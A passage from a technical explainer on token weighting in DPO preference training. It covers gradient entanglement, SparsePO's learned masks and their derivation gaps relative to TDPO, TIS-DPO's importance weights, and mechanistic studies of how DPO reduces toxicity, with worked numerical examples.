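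The probabilities of the opening words can still change despite the cancellation. All positions use the same parameters, so a training step that makes "wanted" more likely can also alter the probability of "recipe".

### When both probabilities move the same way

The DPO loss depends only on the margin. It falls if the chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, but it also falls if both become less likely and the rejected one drops further. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out when this happens. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the whole chosen and rejected responses. After one small step, the two log-probabilities change by approximately

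$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) \approx C\left(\lVert g_c\rVert^2 - \langle g_c,g_r\rangle\right), \qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x) \approx C\left(\langle g_c,g_r\rangle - \lVert g_r\rVert^2\right)$$

where $C$ is the step size times $\beta\sigma(-m)$. The inner product $\langle g_c,g_r\rangle$ multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results, so it is large when both responses would move the parameters the same way. It appears in both formulas, which means that the change in each response depends on the gradient of the other. Yuan and colleagues call this *gradient entanglement*.

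The chosen response becomes more likely only if the inner product is smaller than $\lVert g_c\rVert^2$, and the rejected response becomes less likely only if the inner product is smaller than $\lVert g_r\rVert^2$. Some invented values show the possible outcomes, with changes in units of $C$.

| $\lVert g_c\rVert^2$ | $\lVert g_r\rVert^2$ | $\langle g_c,g_r\rangle$ | Chosen response | Rejected response | Margin between them |
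|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 1 | +3 | −8 | +11 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

The margin grows in every row, so the loss doesn't reveal these failures. In the second row, a good answer becomes less likely, and the lost probability goes to responses that nobody has compared. The third row is more worrying for toxicity because training makes the rejected text more likely.

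On a dataset of ranked summaries, Yuan and colleagues found that the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses rose overall in Mistral 7B and fell overall in Llama-3 8B, while the margin between them increased. They often saw a larger gradient for the rejected response than for the chosen one, which causes both log-probabilities to fall. In safety training, a higher log-probability for particular rejected texts is a change in the wrong direction, although it doesn't prove that the model writes bad text more often.

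### How shared words cause the problem

The inner product tends to be large when the two responses have many words in common. To see why, Yuan and colleagues analysed a simplified model with two responses that differ in one word partway through. After one DPO step, the words before the difference keep their probabilities, as the cancellation argument predicts. The chosen response's distinctive word becomes more likely, but the words after it become less likely, even though they belong to the chosen response.

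The last result follows from the sizes of the gradients. Suppose both responses continue with "sentiment", which has a probability of 0.9 after "positive" and 0.8 after "negative". DPO pushes the word's logit up by $1-0.9=0.1$ in the chosen response and down by $1-0.8=0.2$ in the rejected one, before multiplying by the shared factor. The analysis treats these as pushes on the same quantity, so the net push is downward. It assumes that the shared words are at least as likely in the chosen response as in the rejected one. The total downward push is larger when the shared ending is longer.

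In the experiments, GPT-2 small labeled the sentiment of tweets such as "1 week to my Birthday!" rather than writing in a given tone. The chosen response gave the correct sentiment and the rejected response gave the opposite. In one version, the responses were the single words "Positive" and "Negative". Other versions added "sentiment" or "sentiment based on my judgement" after these words.

The chosen response became more likely only in the single-word version. With the short ending it became less likely, and with the long ending it fell further. The token gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the shared words were almost identical, which agrees with the theory about which words cause the problem. The theory's exact condition matched the results less well because, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, the inner product never crossed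 the threshold in the versions with endings, even though the chosen response's probability fell. They suggest that the formula, an approximation for small steps, may be too loose to locate the threshold.

One of the remedies they propose is a token mask. Each token gets a learnable weight and counts towards the margin only if that weight exceeds a threshold. A penalty on the number of tokens kept favors a sparse mask. Ideally the mask would keep "positive" and "negative" and drop "based on my judgement". The design resembles SparsePO, which appeared in the same month, but they report no test of it in their main text.

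Their own results also show that token weights aren't the only remedy. Several existing losses add a term that directly rewards a higher probability for the chosen response, and with these the chosen summaries became consistently more likely in Mistral 7B. Another method, SPPO, sets a separate target for each response, and with it the probability of the chosen summaries rose while that of the rejected ones fell. All of these methods treat the response as a single unit. Entanglement is therefore a good reason not to rely on the margin alone, but a weaker reason to use token weights.

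### What DPO learns about words without help

The recipe example covers one pair, but training adds up the updates from thousands, so equal weights within each response can produce very unequal results over a dataset. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs, "recipe" occurs in 300 chosen and 300 rejected responses, while "idiot" occurs in 2 chosen and 40 rejected responses. The updates for "recipe" roughly cancel, but the factors for "idiot" add up to 38 × −0.05, or −1.9.

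As "idiot" becomes less likely, the model orders those 40 pairs more confidently, their shared factor shrinks, and the harmless words in them are pushed down less. But suppose the rejected responses are also chattier, so that "Sure" occurs in 260 of them and in only 200 of the chosen ones. Its factors add up to −3.0 at the start, which is larger in magnitude than the insult's total, although spread over many more occurrences. DPO learns whatever distinguishes the two groups of responses, including incidental differences in style. Token weighting helps here only if it can separate these differences from what caused the responses to be rejected.

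In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues make a theoretical case that DPO can learn token differences unaided. They prove that DPO can represent any assignment of rewards to individual tokens, up to changes that leave the best policy the same, and argue that it performs a kind of credit assignment. The exception matters to anyone who wants to interpret the rewards, because moving a point from whatever word follows "pretty" to "pretty" itself doesn't change which policy is best.

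This affects how to read the two film reviews that Christopoulou and colleagues coloured by token reward. They take the high values on "pretty" and "weak" as a sign that DPO was learning which words matter, and those on stray tokens as a sign that it needed a more explicit signal. But "pretty" only intensifies the "good" that follows, so it is an example of reward arriving before the praise, and the same may be true of some of the stray tokens. "Weak" is harder to explain. According to the caption, a darker colour means that the policy gives the token a higher probability than the reference model does, so training for positive reviews would have made "weak" more likely in that sentence. Two reviews are too few to tell whether this is an error in what DPO learned or in how the figure presents it.

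Some of the stray values are probably noise. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) tracked token rewards through a DPO run and found limited overlap between the tokens with the largest rewards early on and those with the largest rewards at the end. The rewards also fluctuated more where the reference model was less certain of the next token (rank correlation 0.86). Earlier work had found large rewards on punctuation and line breaks, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to an early stage of training. If they are right, a method that takes its weights from DPO's rewards too early will emphasise the wrong tokens. Even if the rewards are stable by the end of training, they may not match human judgement.

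### How DPO lowers toxicity inside the model

Researchers can also study what equal weights achieve by looking for changes inside a model that DPO has made less toxic. The relevant parts are *neurons*, units in the layers that process each token. Each neuron has an activation, a number that depends on the text so far, and adds a fixed vector multiplied by this number to the model's internal state. Some of these vectors raise the probability of swear words and insults.

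Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, located such vectors in GPT-2 medium. They then trained the model with ordinary DPO on 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 wrote the non-toxic continuation in each pair normally and the toxic one while steered by a toxicity classifier. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extreme toxicity, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The parameters had hardly changed and the toxic vectors were still there, but they activated less because small changes throughout the network kept the internal state away from the regions that trigger them. Lee and colleagues made the model toxic again by reactivating these vectors.

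This account suggests that a few toxic neurons explain most of what DPO does. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on four models, using the same training pairs for each. In each original model, they selected the 256 neurons whose vectors best matched a toxic direction in the model's internal state. They set those neurons' activations to their average values after DPO, left everything else unchanged, and measured how much of DPO's reduction in toxicity this reproduced.

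| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Only toxic neurons changed | Share of DPO's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |

A stricter selection, limited to neurons whose vectors lay close to recognisably toxic words, gave a share of between 0.4% and 19.7%. The estimate also depends on the measurement method. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* removed the effect of the most toxic neurons instead of giving them their post-DPO activations, and put their share at 31.8%. In all of these estimates, other neurons account for most of the reduction.

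Yang and colleagues found the rest spread thinly across the network. Between 52% and 58% of neurons moved in the less toxic direction, and the others moved the opposite way. When they gave all the neurons in the first group their post-DPO activations, toxicity fell below DPO's level in GPT-2 and Mistral and came close to it in the other two models. This is less surprising given that they had selected those neurons for moving in the less toxic direction. They also represent toxicity by a single direction, and acknowledge that forms such as hate speech and abusive language may need several.

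Weighting a few words may still be reasonable even if toxicity isn't confined to a few neurons. Neurons are parts of the model, active to some degree at every position, while token weights apply to positions in the training text. A loss that counted only the word "idiot" would still send its gradient back through every layer and could change thousands of neurons slightly. Conversely, finding that 256 neurons explained the whole effect wouldn't have shown that the training signal came from a few words. Neither study trained a model with unequal token weights, so their results don't show whether such weights would help.

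Equal weights did not prevent the four models from learning to avoid toxic language. Ordinary DPO cut their toxicity scores by between 50% and 62%, although the pairs made this fairly easy because the toxic continuations came from a model steered towards overt toxicity. The models also became worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text, most clearly Llama, whose average log-loss per token rose from 1.94 to 2.69. This may have happened because training lowered the probability of harmless words along with toxic ones, but it could equally have come from training on artificial pairs. Telling these explanations apart would take a second run on the same pairs, with weights concentrated on the toxic words and the same reduction in toxicity.

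## How does a learned token mask work?

SparsePO gives tokens unequal weights without anyone marking the toxic words. A small network, trained alongside the policy on the same preference pairs, assigns each token a weight. The method extends TDPO, an earlier token-level version of DPO, and takes most of its mathematics from it.

The formulas and gaps described here come from the text that Christopoulou and colleagues first posted in October 2024. They posted a revision on October 31, 2025. The abstract of the version they published that November describes the same two ways of making a mask.

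### TDPO's objective for one position

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed a pattern when DPO trained a model on film reviews. The policy moved away from the reference model faster along the rejected responses than along the chosen ones. To control this movement, they gave every position in a response its own objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\big[A(z)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad A(z)=Q(z)-V$$

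Here $\pi$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the two models' probabilities for the next token, given the prompt and the text so far, and $z$ is a candidate for that token. $Q(z)$ is the expected reward from this position onward if $z$ comes next and the reference model writes the rest. $V$ is the average of $Q$ over the reference model's choices for the next token. The *advantage* $A(z)$ is therefore how much better $z$ is than the reference model's average choice.

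Suppose a review begins "The acting was", and the only possible next words are "good" and "bad". The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. If $Q$ is 0.55 for "good" and 0.45 for "bad", then $V$ is 0.50 and the advantages are +0.05 and −0.05.

The best policy has the same form as in DPO, but for a single token:

$$\pi^*(z)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)\,\exp\!\big(Q(z)/\beta\big)$$

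With $\beta$ at 0.1, "good" gets a probability of 0.73 and "bad" gets 0.27. Solving for $Q$ gives $\beta\log(\pi^*(z)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z))+\beta\log Z$. Unlike in DPO, $Z$ depends on the text so far, so it doesn't cancel between the two responses. But it is the same for every candidate at a given position, so it disappears when $V$ is subtracted from $Q$:

$$A(y_t)=\beta\,\big(\rho_t+K_t\big),\qquad \rho_t=\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t)},\qquad K_t=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

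The first term, $\rho_t$, is the token reward. The second, $K_t$, is the *forward* KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's probabilities and grows quickly when the policy gives very low probability to words that the reference model uses. The penalty uses the *reverse* divergence, which swaps the two models and so averages over the policy's probabilities. If training cuts the probability of "idiot" from 0.01 to 0.00001 at some position and scales up the other words to compensate, the forward divergence is 0.059 and the reverse is 0.010.

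If a response's reward is the sum of its token rewards, that reward equals the value $V$ at the prompt plus the sum of the token advantages. The two responses being compared share a prompt, so $V$ cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, leaving only the difference between their summed advantages. TDPO's loss uses this difference in place of DPO's margin.

TDPO still gives every token reward full weight, so it doesn't single out any words. *TGDPO* (2025), which describes a different token-level method, makes the same point. In that paper's tests on chat benchmarks, TDPO performed very close to DPO.

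Zeng and colleagues also changed the loss after deriving it. The original loss falls when the forward divergence grows along the chosen response, which they didn't want, so their second version blocks the gradient through that term. It also multiplies the whole KL part by $\alpha$, which they set to 0.5 in most experiments.

### A mask on the penalty

Christopoulou and colleagues argue that only the few tokens that indicate a preference need to stay close to the reference model. If the others can move freely, they expect the model to write more varied responses. They multiply TDPO's penalty at each position by a mask value $m_t$:

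$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\big[A(z)\big]-\beta\,m_t\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad \pi^*(z)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(z)}{\beta\,m_t}\right)$$

The solution is TDPO's with $\beta m_t$ in place of $\beta$, so the mask gives each position its own penalty strength. In the film review example, with $\beta$ still at 0.1, it has this effect:

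| Mask value | Probability of "good" | Probability of "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |

A lower mask value lets the policy move further from the reference model, as intended, but it makes the text less varied, because with hardly any penalty the policy writes the highest-value word nearly every time. If the candidate words are all equally good, the best policy matches the reference model at any mask value. The objective therefore gives no reason to expect more variety from a low mask, though training might still produce it in some other way.

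*Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) takes the opposite view, arguing that a method should keep the model close to the reference model on unimportant tokens. It treats the total KL divergence as a limited budget. Diverging on tokens that don't affect the reward uses up part of this budget and leaves less for the tokens that do.

### The loss with two masks

Repeating TDPO's steps with $\beta m_t$ in place of $\beta$ puts the same factor $m_t$ on the token reward and on the KL term. Christopoulou and colleagues also allow these to differ, with a reward mask $m_u$ and a divergence mask $m_d$. The loss is then

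$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(u-\delta)\big]$$

$$u=\beta\sum_{t\in y_c}m_{u,t}\,\rho_t-\beta\sum_{t\in y_r}m_{u,t}\,\rho_t,\qquad \delta=\beta\sum_{t\in y_r}m_{d,t}\,K_t-\beta\sum_{t\in y_c}m_{d,t}\,K_t$$

where $u-\delta$ is the margin and each sum runs over the tokens of one response. During training, the current policy $\pi_\theta$ takes the place of $\pi^*$. This is the form that follows from TDPO. The 2024 text has a different $\delta$, which matters for the comparison with TDPO and comes up again below.

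Setting the masks to 0 or 1 shows what each one does.

| Reward mask | Divergence mask | Contribution of the token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Same as in TDPO's first version |
| 1 | 0 | Same as in DPO |
| 0 | 1 | KL term only, which is the same whichever word is written there |
| 0 | 0 | None |

If every mask value is 1, the loss becomes that of TDPO's first version, which has no blocked gradient or $\alpha$. If every value is 0, the margin is always zero and the policy learns nothing. When both masks are 0 for only some tokens, the probabilities of those tokens can still change, because training on other tokens updates the parameters they share.

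In the objective, a mask value close to 0 frees the policy to pursue reward at that position. In the loss, which is what matters for training, a value of 0 means that the preference data no longer affects the token. The formula $A(y_t)=\beta m_t(\rho_t+K_t)$ connects the two meanings. As $m_t$ shrinks, the policy has to move further to represent the same advantage. At exactly 0, every word has an advantage of 0, so the method treats the position as irrelevant to the preference.

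### The recipe example with a mask

In the recipe example, the rejected response was "Sure take this recipe you idiot". Suppose the reward mask is 0.1 for each of the five harmless words and 1 for the insult. The weights add up to 1.5, so the insult's share of the total rises from one sixth under equal weighting to two thirds.

At the first training step the policy equals the reference model, so every KL divergence is at its minimum of zero, where its gradient is also zero, and the divergence mask has no effect yet. The table below shows how the reward mask changes the push on each word, with $\beta$ at 0.1 and the same invented probabilities as before. The last two columns account for the larger pushes on unlikely words.

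| Token | Mask | Factor without mask | Factor with mask | Share of push without mask | Share of push with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.1 | −0.05 | −0.005 | 19% | 6% |
| take | 0.1 | −0.05 | −0.005 | 21% | 7% |
| this | 0.1 | −0.05 | −0.005 | 12% | 4% |
| recipe | 0.1 | −0.05 | −0.005 | 9% | 3% |
| you | 0.1 | −0.05 | −0.005 | 16% | 5% |
| idiot | 1 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 23% | 75% |

The insult's own factor is still −0.05, because at this step a mask that never goes above 1 can only reduce the pushes on other words. Later in training, though, the mask makes the push on the insult fade more slowly. Suppose training has lowered the log-probability of each harmless word by 0.5 and that of "idiot" by 1, and has left the chosen response unchanged. Without a mask, the margin is 0.35 and the shared factor has fallen from 0.05 to 0.041. With the mask, the harmless words add less to the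 margin, so it is only 0.125 and the factor is 0.047.

In a long response, small weights on harmless words can add up to far more than the weight on a single insult. If 199 harmless words have a weight of 0.1 each, they total 19.9, and an insult with a weight of 1 gets under 5% of the overall weight. The insult would dominate only if the other weights were at or very near zero, which is a good practical reason to want a sparse mask.

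### MaPO takes its mask from activations

Christopoulou and colleagues propose two ways to compute the weights. *MaPO* (unrelated to the image-model method of the same name) computes them from the reference model's internal activations and adds no trainable parameters. At each position, every activation function in the model outputs a list of numbers. MaPO averages each list, then standardises these averages across the response by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The mask value at a position is the average of its standardised values across the feed-forward, attention and residual parts of all layers. MaPO uses this value in both the reward mask and the divergence mask.

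Suppose a response ends with the words "recipe", "you" and "idiot", and one activation function has averages of 1, 2 and 6 on them. If we ignore the other words, the mean of these averages is 3 and their standard deviation is 2.16, so the standardised values are −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39. The insult gets the largest weight, but the other two weights are negative.

MaPO, as described, must produce some negative weights unless every weight is zero. Standardised values sum to zero over a response, and so does their average across activation functions. When a reward weight is negative, training does the opposite of what is intended and lowers the probability of a token in the chosen response or raises that of a token in the rejected one. Clipping or rescaling the values would prevent this, but the 2024 text mentions neither.

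MaPO calculates its weights without using preference labels. It would therefore give a sentence the same weights whether the response was chosen or rejected, and whether the model was being trained on politeness or film reviews. If it emphasises "idiot", it does so because the reference model's activations are unusually high at that word, which may be unrelated to why people object to it.

### The learned mask

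The other variant learns its weights during preference training. It reads the reference model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that each layer produces at each position. Each layer $l$ has a learned vector $w^{(l)}$ and a learned offset $b^{(l)}$, and a final vector $w_o$ combines the results:

$$m^{(l)}_t=\mathrm{ReLU}\!\big(h^{(l)}_t\cdot w^{(l)}+b^{(l)}\big),\qquad m_t=\mathrm{ReLU}\!\big([m^{(1)}_t,\dots,m^{(L)}_t]\cdot w_o\big)$$

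ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. This gives the mask its exact zeros, and the network can produce more or fewer of them during training.

For example, a model might have two layers and a final vector of (0.4, 0.2). If the layers score "idiot" at 2 and 1, its mask value is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. If they score "recipe" at −0.5 and 0.5, the first ReLU sets the negative score to 0, and the mask value is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

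The mask adds few parameters to the model. GPT-2-large has 36 layers with hidden states of 1,280 numbers, so one mask has about 46,000 learned parameters, compared with more than 700 million in the model. Using independent masks for reward and divergence doubles the number of mask parameters. After training, developers discard the masks and use the policy like any other language model.

Christopoulou and colleagues tested some of these design choices on Pythia-410M, a small language model, with 7,000 preference pairs. Using all layers gave an average score of 7.74 on a set of reasoning and instruction-following benchmarks, compared with 7.03 for the last layer alone. Adding a second step to the last layer's network gave 7.00. But changing only the strength of *weight decay*, a penalty that keeps the mask's parameters small, moved the average between 7.46 and 8.14 with no clear trend. The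 gain from using all layers is about as large as this variation, so it could be noise.

### What the mask learns from

The loss determines how the weights change. Raising the reward mask by one unit changes the margin by $\beta\rho_t$ on a chosen token and by $-\beta\rho_t$ on a rejected token. Training therefore tends to raise the weights on chosen tokens that have become more likely and rejected tokens that have become less likely. It tends to lower the weights on chosen tokens that have become less likely and rejected tokens that have become more likely.

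The mask thus reinforces changes that the policy has already started to make. At the first step, all token rewards are zero, so the preference pairs give the mask no signal, and its initial values influence which tokens the policy changes first. If early token rewards are as unstable in SparsePO as Zhao and colleagues found them in DPO, the mask could preserve some of the noise. Later weight changes could correct this, but a ReLU output of 0 passes no gradient back, so a token with a mask value of 0 can recover only if updates for other tokens happen to change the shared mask parameters in a way that raises its value.

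The divergence mask has a different problem: a KL divergence is never negative, so each KL term always pushes its own weight in the same direction. The loss falls when the weight on a penalised divergence shrinks or the weight on a rewarded divergence grows. A network trained on this signal alone would learn to remove the restraint that the KL term was supposed to provide. Using the same network for both responses limits this, because a hidden state that occurs in both must get the same weight.

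### Why separate networks could overfit

Christopoulou and colleagues first tried two mask networks per layer, one for chosen responses and one for rejected ones. They report in a footnote that this led to *overfitting*, where a model fits its training data in ways that don't carry over to new data. They don't explain why, but the loss suggests a reason.

Separate mask networks for the chosen and rejected responses have access to the preference label, because the label determines which network is used. Suppose the token rewards add up to +1 for the chosen response and +2 for the rejected one. With equal weights, the margin is $-\beta$, so the policy ranks the pair incorrectly. If the chosen network outputs 3 for every token and the rejected network outputs 0.1, the margin without the KL terms becomes $\beta(3-0.2)=2.8\beta$. The ranking is now correct, although the policy hasn't changed.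 Such pairs are realistic, since Yuan and colleagues found that DPO often moves both responses' probabilities in the same direction.

These gains disappear when the mask is removed at the end of training. A larger margin also reduces the shared factor, so the policy gets smaller updates from pairs it still ranks incorrectly. The divergence masks would have the same freedom, since one network could shrink its mask weights to zero and the other could raise its mask weights without limit.

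A single network can do this only if the text shows which response people rejected, as it sometimes does. If rejected responses tend to begin with a chatty "Sure", for example, a shared network can learn to recognise that style and set its weights accordingly. In the dialogue experiments, Christopoulou and colleagues used weight decay on the mask parameters and an L1 penalty, which increases with the total size of the mask values and so discourages both very large weights and small unnecessary ones.

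### Zeros, large values and two masks

The derivation assumes that mask values lie between some small positive number and 1, but the learned mask satisfies neither limit. A mask value of exactly zero causes a division by zero in the formula for the best policy. A developer could restore the assumption by adding a small constant to every value, but the mask would then no longer be sparse.

Mask values above 1 cause fewer problems, since the algebra works for any positive number. A mask value of 3 with $\beta$ at 0.1 gives a penalty strength of 0.3 at that position. Such values do make $\beta$ harder to interpret. With a common mask, doubling every mask value has the same effect on the loss as doubling $\beta$, so two runs with the same nominal $\beta$ may have quite different penalties. Comparisons between SparsePO and DPO at equal $\beta$ are therefore less informative than they seem.

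The derivation also produces only one mask, because the factors on the token reward and the KL term come from the same penalty. By definition, the advantage must average to zero over the reference model's next-token choices. With separate masks, the average is $\beta(m_d-m_u)K_t$, which is zero only if the masks agree or the policy hasn't moved from the reference model. The derivation therefore doesn't support independent masks, though they could still work well in practice. The same applies to TDPO's second version, because its $\alpha$ also weights the two terms differently.

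### Does the mask mark a word or a position?

For $Z$ to cancel in the derivation, the mask at position $t$ must depend only on the text before that position, not on the word written there. If one response reads "Here is the recipe you wanted" and the other "Here is the recipe you idiot", the text before the last word is identical, so "wanted" and "idiot" must have the same weight. The mask can therefore mark a position where an insult is likely, whether or not one appears there.

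This restriction matters less when earlier words hint at what follows, as in a paragraph that is already hostile. An insult that comes without warning would get no special weight, but the word after it might, because by then the insult is part of the preceding text.

The 2024 paper is inconsistent about which kind of mask SparsePO uses. It writes the learned mask as a function of the earlier tokens, $m(y^{<t})$, but computes it from the hidden state of the current one, $\mathbf{H}(y^t)$. In these models, the hidden state at a token's position already includes that token and is used to predict the next one. If the code uses $\mathbf{H}(y^t)$ as written, the network can recognise "idiot" and give it a high weight. If it instead uses the state from one position earlier, the derivation holds, but the weight at a position doesn't depend on which token fills it, so SparsePO can't do what its motivation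 describes.

A mask that depends on the current word is a reasonable way to weight tokens, but the loss no longer follows from the objective. A similar derivation would be possible, but it would need a mask value for every word in the vocabulary at every position, rather than just for the word in the response.

MaPO standardises activations over the whole response, so the weight of an early word depends partly on later words. This is a further problem, because the derivation doesn't allow it under either reading.

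### The sign of the KL term

The remaining gap concerns the claim that all-ones masks give back TDPO. Subtracting $V$ leaves minus the reference model's average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. By the definition of KL divergence,

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}\right]=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

so the two minus signs turn into a plus, and the token reward gains a forward divergence. Zeng and colleagues have this in both their derivation and their published code. *CHiP* (2025), which adapts TDPO to models that handle images as well as text, also describes the term as a difference in forward KL. In the appendix to the 2024 SparsePO text, however, the average becomes $+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, with the opposite sign and the models in the opposite order. The token reward then loses a reverse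 divergence, and the main text's loss has the same form.

The film review example can check both versions, since its true advantages are known. With the mask at 1 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the best policy gives "good" a probability of 0.73, and the formulas produce these values:

| Formula for the advantage | "good" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| True value | +0.050 | −0.050 |
| TDPO: token reward plus forward KL | +0.050 | −0.050 |
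| SparsePO, 2024: token reward minus reverse KL | +0.027 | −0.073 |
| Token reward plus reverse KL | +0.049 | −0.051 |

TDPO's formula recovers the advantages exactly, but the 2024 formula doesn't. The last row shows that the sign causes nearly all of the error, while the direction of the divergence makes little difference in this case.

The wrong sign also reverses what the KL part of the loss encourages. TDPO's first version favors more divergence from the reference model along the chosen response and less along the rejected one, while the 2024 SparsePO loss does the opposite. The change on the chosen side is arguably an improvement, since Zeng and colleagues blocked that gradient in their second version. But TDPO was designed to control divergence along rejected responses, which the SparsePO loss encourages. With either sign, a divergence mask of 0 removes a pull toward the reference model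 for tokens in one response and a push away from it for tokens in the other.

The formulas alone don't show which loss the experiments used. If Christopoulou and colleagues added masks to Zeng and colleagues' code, their KL term would have had the same sign as TDPO's, and setting every mask to one would have given TDPO. If they implemented the loss as printed, the comparison with TDPO would mix the effect of the masks with that of the KL term's opposite sign. The difference would be small early in training, when KL divergences are much smaller than token rewards. For example, raising the probability of "good" from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a token reward of 0.18 but a reverse divergence of only 0.02. The difference would grow as the policy moved further from the reference model, which SparsePO's masks are supposed to allow.

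## Where else can token weights come from?

SparsePO learns its mask from the preference loss while the policy is still changing, so an early mistake in the mask can affect what the policy learns next. Most other methods get their weights elsewhere, such as from a second model, a comparison of the two responses, the reference model's attention, or gradients. We can compare these methods on the recipe example. The rejected answer, "Sure take this recipe you idiot", is polite apart from one word. Equal weights give that word 17% of the total, but they would give a single insult in an otherwise polite 200-word answer only 0.5%.

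### Contrasting two models

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *TIS-DPO*, compare each token's probability under two models, one inclined towards good responses and one towards bad ones. They justify this with *importance sampling*, a way to estimate an average over one distribution $p$ from samples of another distribution $q$. Each sample counts in proportion to $p/q$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p}[f(z)]=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\!\left[f(z)\,\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}\right]$$

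Here $q$ is the real preference data, and $p$ is an ideal dataset in which the next token has the same expected reward at every position, so that equal weights would do no harm. No such dataset exists. Liu and colleagues therefore look for the distribution that has the required expected reward and is closest to the real data in KL divergence. Its probabilities are those of the real data divided by

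$$w(z)=k\,\exp\big(\mu\,r(z)\big)$$

where $r(z)$ is the token's reward, and $k$ and $\mu$ are constants for a given preceding text.

Suppose that after "The acting was", the chosen reviews continue with "good" 80% of the time and "bad" 20% of the time, with rewards of +1 and −1. The expected reward is 0.6. If the ideal dataset has an expected reward of 0, each word must occur half the time, so $w$ is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for "good" and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for "bad".

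Importance sampling multiplies each token's advantage in the training objective by $1/w$ and leaves the KL penalty unchanged. This gives the same best policy as multiplying the penalty by $w$, as SparsePO does with its mask. Solving for the reward then puts $w$ in front of the token reward in the loss, so "good" counts four times as much as "bad" in a chosen review. TIS-DPO's loss therefore has the same form as SparsePO's with a common mask, but the mask values come from a different source. TIS-DPO also subtracts its KL term, as the 2024 SparsePO text does. The minus sign is correct in TIS-DPO because Liu and colleagues average the token values over the policy's next words, whereas TDPO averages them over the reference model's. Removing the KL term hardly changed Liu and colleagues' results.

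The argument that equal token rewards are ideal is weak. It relies on an upper bound on how often a chosen response has a lower average token reward than the rejected one, and this bound rises as the range of token rewards widens. But a higher bound doesn't mean that such pairs are more common, and the inequality behind it assumes that token rewards are independent, which is unlikely for words in the same sentence.

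Nobody knows the true token rewards, so Liu and colleagues estimate them from the two models, $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$:

$$w_t=k\,\exp\!\left(\mu\cdot\mathrm{clamp}\!\left(\log\frac{\pi^+(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi^-(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},\,L,\,U\right)\right)$$

The clamp replaces values below $L$ with $L$ and values above $U$ with $U$. The settings are $k=1$, $L=-0.5$ and $U=1.5$, with $\mu=1$ for chosen responses and $\mu=-1$ for rejected ones. In the theory, $k$ and $\mu$ must vary with the preceding text to keep the expected reward constant, so fixing them loses the property that motivated the method. The derivation also assumes that a weight depends only on the position, but the formula makes it depend on the token at that position. SparsePO has the same inconsistency.

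Suppose the good model gives "idiot" a probability of 0.001 and the bad model gives it 0.02. The log ratio is −3.0, the clamp raises it to −0.5, and the weight is 1.65. If the other words are equally likely under both models, each has a weight of 1, and the insult's share rises from 17% to 25% in the short answer but only from 0.5% to 0.8% in the long one. The clamp can also give a slur the same weight as a slightly brusque word. With $L$ at −4, the insult would have a weight of 20 and a 9% share of the long answer, but performance fell when Liu and colleagues widened the limits to −4 and 8.

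They tried three ways to make the two models. The one that takes the least computation uses a single model with two instructions, one telling it to be a harmless assistant and the other a harmful one. Another trains one copy on the chosen responses and a second copy on the rejected ones. The last trains one copy with DPO and a second with DPO on swapped labels. The two methods that involve training take about three times as much computation per epoch as DPO, since they train two extra models before the policy.

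The DPO version has the same problems as DPO's token rewards, including the tendency to reward a word that comes before the praise. Liu and colleagues also noticed that average weights rose with position in long responses. Some of the averages they plot are negative, which an exponential cannot be, so the plots may show the log ratios. They tried to correct the trend by multiplying each weight by 0.995 for every preceding token, which would leave an insult at the 200th token with 37% of its weight. D²PO, which weights tokens by position alone, also gives earlier tokens more weight, so neither rule suits an answer that turns rude at the end.

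### Training a separate scorer

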